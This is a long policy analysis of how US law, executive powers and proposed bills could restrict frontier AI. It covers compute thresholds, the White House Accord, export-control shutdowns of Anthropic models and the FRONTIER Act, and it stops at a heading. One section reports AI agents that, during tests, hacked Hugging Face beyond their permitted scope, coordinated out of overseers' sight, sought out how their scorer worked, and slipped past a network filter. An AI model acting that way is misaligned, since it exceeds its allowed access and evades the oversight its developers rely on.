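# How a future US government could restrict frontier AI: domestic law, agreement with China, and enforcement

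## What limits are proposed, and what rules exist already?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their day. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, applies the label to models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so a model that counts as frontier this year may not next year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

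As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law written to limit how American companies train or use frontier models. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, President Trump has taken a few ad hoc measures under older powers, and some states have passed their own laws. Proposals for further rules range from mandatory accident reports to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The next chances to change the rules will come when a new Congress sits in January 2027 and a new president takes office in January 2029.

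### From chips to release

A developer trains a model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, in data centres. The chips process vast amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Later stages of training give the model tasks and reward success. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

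Legislators need a way to tell a frontier model from the thousands of small ones, and most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of word fragments ("tokens") that the model reads in training. A trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens make about 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law and in several bills. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages some 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would need about a month to reach the threshold, and 10,000 would need more than nine months.

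A training-compute threshold is convenient for lawmakers because developers can calculate in advance whether a planned run will cross it, and runs that large require large computing facilities. But compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a model often does better when given more time to work on an answer, without any additional training.

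After training a model, a company deploys it internally. Staff test the model and use it to write software and, increasingly, to help build its successor. If AI systems ever do most of the work of building their successors, the result would be recursive self-improvement, and it would happen at this stage, out of public view. The last stage is release, when most American laboratories sell access to the model but keep the weights on their own servers, so they can withdraw access later. A developer that publishes the weights (an "open-weight" model) cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

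A government can step in at each of these points. It can control who buys chips, require notice of a training run or forbid it, set security rules for the weights, inspect what happens inside the company, test a model before release, or order it off the market afterwards. So far Washington has mostly acted on chip sales and released models. It restricts chip exports, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models. Washington has done much less about how companies train models and use them internally, which is where things went wrong in 2026.

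### Why limits are on the agenda

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, with tools such as a browser.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but Hugging Face was not part of the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mostly looking for information on how the test's scorer worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious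 software package from one of those models ran on 15 systems.

Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a two-week halt to part of the company's training in August and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards success at tasks). Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a pause of training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed that decision to an agent that had slipped past a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press attributed it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government sites. Days later Reuters,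 citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

All the break-ins happened in tests with no customer involved, so a rule that applies only to release would not have covered them. The pauses suggest that a frontier developer can stop a training run at short notice and stay in business, but each company chose how long its pause lasted.

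Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to pace the development of new models. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, while Trump attributed the alarm to "negative forces". Voters seem more concerned than Trump. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC midterm exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But that question covers concerns as different as rogue agents and electricity bills, so it is weak evidence of demand for any particular limit on frontier models.

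### Six degrees of restriction

Proposals differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the developer. From the mildest to the strictest:

1. Disclosure. The developer publishes its safety plans and reports accidents, and otherwise does as it likes. Utah's HB 286 would have given large developers 15 days to report a safety incident; it died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts, after a White House letter against it.
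2. Outside testing. Somebody other than the developer examines the model. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, Newsday reported, federal agencies can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.
3. Emergency order. An official can instruct a developer to limit, suspend or shut down a particular model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that carry catastrophic risks.
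4. Licence. Nothing happens until the government gives permission. An example would be a rule that nobody may start a training run above 10^26 operations without a permit.
5. Cap or pause. Nobody gets permission above a certain size, or before a certain date: say, no training run above 10^27 operations until 2030.
6. Ban. A statute makes it a crime to build superintelligence, with no expiry date.

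Moving from emergency orders to licensing is the big step because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. An emergency power lets a developer proceed unless an official finds a reason to object, whereas a licensing rule makes the developer wait for approval, so inaction by officials in effect blocks the developer.

In practice, this distinction is less clear. In June 2026 OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group critical of Trump, calls this a de facto licensing system, though Trump's June order expressly disclaims creating one. The group has a point about the effect in this case, but because OpenAI complied, we don't know whether it could have refused.

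### What makes a limit realistic

Four things decide whether a restriction is realistic, and a proposal can do well on three and still fail.

An official must have legal authority to impose a limit on frontier AI. A company that stands to lose billions from an order has a strong reason to sue, and a court will ask which statute the official acted under.

If existing law is not enough, the proposal needs a majority in the House, in most cases sixty senators to end debate, and then either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so any strict bill would risk a veto until January 2029.

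Whether anyone can check compliance depends partly on how Congress writes the rule and partly on staff. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't check whether a model is "safe" until somebody defines a test. If Congress wanted compulsory testing, it would first have to build most of the agency to do it. The federal centre that assesses new models, a division of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

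The last test is whether the limit survives a change of government. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023 and issued an executive order on AI the same year. Trump repealed the order, as he had promised in his campaign. A new president could repeal Trump's own orders just as easily in January 2029. A statute lasts longer because repealing it requires a new majority in Congress, but a future administration can still underfund it or decline to enforce it.

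### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch, and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names Satya Nadella among those who attended but did not sign. His company, Microsoft, also builds frontier models.

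On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to "replace the term" artificial intelligence, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. For now, the new term has the same meaning that artificial intelligence has in federal statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026). A Super Intelligence policy from this administration may therefore cover ordinary AI, such as customer-service chatbots. Superintelligence as one word, which some bills would ban, means AI that surpasses humans. The order also told officials to work on a statutory definition of the new term, and if Congress were to adopt one, the confusion between the two terms would become part of federal law.

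Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories promised. Internal controls monitor a model during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking into other systems. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and fixes them when they don't. An external auditor makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor. As written, these controls cover the stage at which the July break-in happened, which a test before release would not. But the findings go only to the company's own board, not to the government or the public.

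Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. It may still have some indirect force. Arnold & Porter point out that such commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed, and that could matter in a negligence suit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. It has opened an investigation of several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories also run a legal risk when they meet to agree on standards, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

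Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump presented the force as a follow-up to the Accord, but in October El Cronista found nothing in the published material that gave it an enforcement role. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

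The force did set dates when it met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* summarises a White House statement, which says the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. An outsider can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, at least if they name their auditors. The statement includes no penalty for missing them.

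The force's charter also gives it 120 days to report to the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. One question in the charter is whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. The administration is therefore considering the mildest of the six degrees, even though it rules out regulation.

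### The state laws

California already has a law written for frontier developers that it can enforce in court. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the same office of a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large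 developers.

California defines a critical incident narrowly, though. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which physically harmed nobody, would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

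Neither law lets an official stop a training run or a release. Illinois goes slightly further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and California passed laws this autumn to validate AI auditors, though the profession barely exists yet. Congress could override these state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

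## What could a president restrict without a new law?

No statute specifically gives the president authority over AI models, so presidents have turned to older laws on war production, exports, foreign emergencies and government purchasing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum, covers eleven groups of such laws and concludes that, even together, they can't support a full licensing system. But two years later the Commerce Department used one of these laws to take two Anthropic models off the market. The older laws give the president some power over the release of models, and much less over what a company does before release.

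### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the president could direct industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their records and premises. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the security of their weights and their safety test results. Commerce began collecting reports in January 2024 and later proposed a rule to make them quarterly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final or any court had ruled on the order.

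A future president could reissue Biden's order. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) argues that this would be unlawful. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the DPA or to study the country's industrial capacity, and the DPA is about securing supplies, whereas Biden wanted to limit the harms of a product. The Institute for Law & AI finds this kind of objection weak, given how often Congress has widened the DPA's definition of national defence, but it concedes that permanent reporting is unusual. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and as of 2024 it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. A new survey of frontier developers would be easier to defend legally than a standing duty to report. Making a company hand over its model for testing would be harder still to justify, because *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) found nothing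 in the DPA that neatly fits.

Even on the broadest reading, section 705 only lets the government collect information. If a report showed that a dangerous training run would start on Monday, officials could not use section 705 to stop it.

Title I of the act goes further by letting the president make companies fill government contracts first and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. The Institute for Law & AI sketches how this might become a partial licensing system, in which the government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that meet its conditions, or order the others to put different work ahead of their next frontier model. Nobody has tried anything like this. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and in the covid pandemic the government used its priority over other customers to get more masks and ventilators. Presidents have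 stretched the act, but they did so to increase supply. Mehra's examples include Trump's order to keep meat plants open and Biden's to speed up baby formula production. A court would probably be suspicious if a president used a production law to keep chips idle.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is perhaps more useful. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they make a voluntary agreement with the president's approval, though the president can't make anyone join. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that laboratories could use such an agreement to pause, or to limit how fast their training runs grow. The protection would be valuable to the signatories of the White House Accord, who already face antitrust suits. Trump invoked the section for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.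 Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the preparation took nine months, which is slow for an emergency.

Parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) may also no longer be in force, because most of its powers were due to expire in September 2025. Section 708 has no expiry date, so its use in June doesn't show that Congress renewed the rest. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the administration was steering DPA money to a gas pipeline, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* described a plan to spend more on fuel refining. These reports suggest that Congress renewed the act but don't prove it. A developer that wanted to resist an order under section 705 or Title I would start by arguing that those powers had expired.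 If the power to demand reports has lapsed, the Federal Trade Commission could partly replace it, because it can compel companies to supply information for an industry study without accusing them of anything.

### How export law shut down two models

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. Under these rules, an American company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California has exported it. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed letter", which immediately requires it to get a licence for a specified export, with no public consultation. In August 2022 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

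The events that led to this tool's use on AI models began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an order on testing such models before release, then abruptly postponed the signing in late May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, but the version that Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

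Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, a disclaimer that critics soon cited against Trump. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already had.

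Ten days later, on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used some of that authority in a letter to Anthropic. He told the company that it needed a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times). The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why he thought the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from hacking tasks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody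 raised that concern with the company.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

Lutnick's letter did not restrict American users, who lost access to the models only because Anthropic had no quick way to identify them. A developer that checks its customers' nationality could comply with the same letter and keep serving Americans. If the big laboratories now build such checks, a letter like this, the government's most effective tool in 2026, will be weaker next time.

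On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group, which Sam Altman called "bad news" for his customers. Late on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The directive had lasted eighteen days. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's June order called for, but they did not publish it, so outsiders don't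 know its terms.

### Was the directive legal?

Lutnick cited two grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) examined. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a clause in the EAR that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the clause concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians.

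The bigger novelty was treating remote access as an export. A user of a hosted model sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power, though legislators sometimes write bills to settle a doubt.

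The models also fit awkwardly under the EAR. The EAR defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick never identified that item. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a rule on exports of model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, but weights can cross a border like any other file.

The government's best reply is that controlling only the weights would miss the danger, because a foreign intelligence service that can query a hacking model gets much of the benefit without holding the weights. This is a good reason for Congress to extend the law to cover such access, but a weaker reason to think the law already covers it.

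On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington over the shutdown. The company relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It called the shutdown an "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working with it. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Because the court never ruled on Commerce's powers, a future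 commerce secretary could send the same letter, and a developer could challenge it with the same arguments.

The EAR also generally don't apply to software that its maker has published for anyone to use. A developer that planned to post its weights online could argue that the export rules don't cover the release. If that failed, it could make a free-speech argument, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software.

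### Emergency powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who has declared an emergency can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. This covers a subscription sold to a customer in Paris, whether or not the sale counts as an export. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling access abroad, or require foreign developers to meet safety conditions before selling in the United States. Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA for a proposed rule that would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs.

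However, the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Chinese hackers using an American model would meet that test, but it would be hard to argue that an American model escaping from an American lab test does. The act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights or answers count as either. Federal judges relied partly on those exemptions when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, so a president who used the act to restrict AI would risk being blocked too.

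In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case about Trump's tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, and the majority held that this word does not include the power to impose tariffs. A ban on selling model access to certain foreigners would be legally safer than a tariff, because the act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. But a president who declared a foreign emergency and then used the act to tell American companies how to train models at home would be claiming a large power from a general word, as the Court had just refused to allow.

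The wording of Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 appears to give the president more power. In a war or national emergency, the president can close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves, if they could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress had in mind transmitters that might guide enemy aircraft. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the wording could arguably cover most computers and data centres, which would let the president shut down training. But Roosevelt in 1941 and Truman in 1951 used the section to control radio stations, and Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject extending it to AI.

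### Buying power

The president has more freedom when the government is the customer. Under the Procurement Act, a president can set conditions for federal contracts if they are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts have applied that test leniently. A contract clause could require AI suppliers to follow safety rules during training and submit models for review before release. This would in effect be a licensing requirement for companies that want federal contracts.

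Other developers could give up their federal contracts rather than comply. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, for example, was worth $200 million, while investors valued the company at more than $900 billion. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a tougher rule that would forbid contractors to deal with any developer that ignores the restrictions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing to both the government and AI developers, so this rule could put pressure even on a developer with no federal contract. The institute calls the idea novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court.

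The Trump administration has used its buying power against Anthropic, though its aim was to loosen limits on a model's use. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War) declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

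Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California threw out one as illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges upheld the other. Under the statute in that case, supply-chain risk includes the risk that somebody may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks qualifies, whatever the motive. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

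If the ruling stands, a developer can lose federal work because of how it trains its models. A future administration could use that to encourage safety, for instance by excluding a company whose security is so poor that an outsider could tamper with its models. It could also punish a company for building in restrictions, as the Pentagon did. Either way, the statute only covers what agencies and their contractors use, so the developer can still train the model and sell it to everybody else.

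### Is this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress accuses the administration of de facto licensing because it controls the standards, the choice of early users and the date of public release. The accusation was close to literally true for Anthropic in June, when Lutnick's letter required a licence, with penalties for going ahead without one.

OpenAI's case is less clear, because either fear of government action or its own interests could explain its cooperation. No published rule stopped it from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. The center argues that every later "voluntary" request carries the threat of similar action. This is plausible, but companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. In May, Ball and Frazier suggested that laboratories might agree to a short testing period because none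 of them wants to be the one that skipped the test before a major cyberattack, though they called this the biggest "if" in their proposal.

The United States in effect has licensing for the release of hosted models, as long as no developer defies it. The arrangement is fragile because the threat behind it depends on a reading of export law that no court has approved, and on developers' inability to separate foreign users from American ones. It also lacks a public standard. Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government might be using. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which was roughly the basis of Anthropic's defence. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if competitors' models have it too, and that would cover nearly every frontier model. Mayer Brown suggests that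 BIS could use existing law to publish technical thresholds in a special category of its export list, so that developers would at least know which models were restricted.

### Speed and abuse

The same vagueness worries people who fear a vindictive president. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but denies it to the Democrats, or that delays one company's release while letting through a competitor that the president's family has invested in. If the framework were secret, nobody outside would know. These scenarios are hypothetical, but the Pentagon dispute makes them hard to dismiss. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that Judge Lin found officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". The D.C. Circuit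 saw no such retaliation in the designation it reviewed, and attributed the exclusion to a failed contract negotiation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being named a security threat.

But some dangers require a faster response than ordinary regulation allows. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months. If a model can help people hack into hospitals and power grids, a week of public access may do damage that no later rule can repair. Hoefer points out that a government that waits for proof may act too late. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted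 Mythos.

But an official can act quickly without secrecy by issuing an order immediately and publishing the reasons a few days later, and a judge can review the order while it remains in force. The government published no explanation for the June directive, which ended before a court could rule on it. A president who restricts a model for two or three weeks at a time could avoid judicial review almost indefinitely. This risk seems a stronger objection than the claim that presidents should have no such power. Congress could address it by granting a temporary power that requires disclosure and provides access to the courts.

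### What stays out of reach

| Stage | What existing powers allow | What they do not clearly allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Requiring licences for exports; putting government orders first | Refusing chips to an American developer |
| Training | Demanding reports; setting terms for federal contractors; keeping foreign staff away from controlled technology | Forbidding a training run by American staff |
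| Internal deployment | The same as for training | Ordering a company to stop using its own model |
| Release | Requiring licences for foreign users; excluding a model from federal work | Blocking sales to Americans; stopping the publication of weights |

A company could train a model in Texas on chips it already owns, with American staff, and use it only to build the next model. If the company had no foreign customers or federal contracts, a president might be able to make it file reports, but could stop it only by relying on the untested allocation power in the Defense Production Act or on the radio transmitter provisions of the Communications Act of 1934.

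AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a licence requirement that shut those people out could slow a training run badly. But the EAR don't treat green-card holders as foreign persons, and a company could reorganise its teams around those who are still allowed to work. The requirement might therefore cause a serious delay without stopping the run.

After the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, OpenAI voluntarily paused training. If the company had refused, the president could have threatened its contracts and foreign sales, but he would have had no clear authority under existing law to order the pause.

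## How would audits, incident reports and emergency orders work?

Two bills would give officials that authority. Both came before the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combines regular supervision of developers with an emergency power for the commerce secretary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as POLITICO (2026) reported.

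Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version of her bill that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so her July bill is still the only version with detailed rules.

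### Who would have duties

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer's obligations depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each model it releases; report critical incidents |
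| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts about five companies in the top tier. It supports having no revenue minimum in the bottom tier, because an earlier draft would have let a well-funded lab with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations.

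That fixes only part of the problem. A company has to meet both money tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it also kept its models in-house, it would have no releases to report on, and its only regular duty would be to report incidents, even if its models were doing most of the work of building their successors.

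The compute threshold could also become outdated. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed developers to train an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that model.

### Auditors and verifiers

A large developer's safety framework would have to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it protects model weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The framework would focus on catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the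 model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. But a company with a lax framework could pass that audit, so the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. The organisation could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including those the company uses only internally.

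The verifier would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to fix, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company would have to send the government the verifier's judgment and publish a redacted copy of the report. The under secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

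Verifiers would apply a vague standard. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that expects a model to cure several cancers might accept a 1% chance of disaster, while a more cautious one would refuse. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two licensed verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

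The bill does not directly penalise a developer for rejecting a verifier's advice, as long as the developer files its reports. The verifier's main leverage is its duty to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, it had lost its independence from the industry, or its methods had become obsolete. The verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. It may also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of, since an unnecessary recommendation would do them little harm.

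The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first licence came in spring 2028, these developers could wait until spring 2029 to hire one.

### Incident reports

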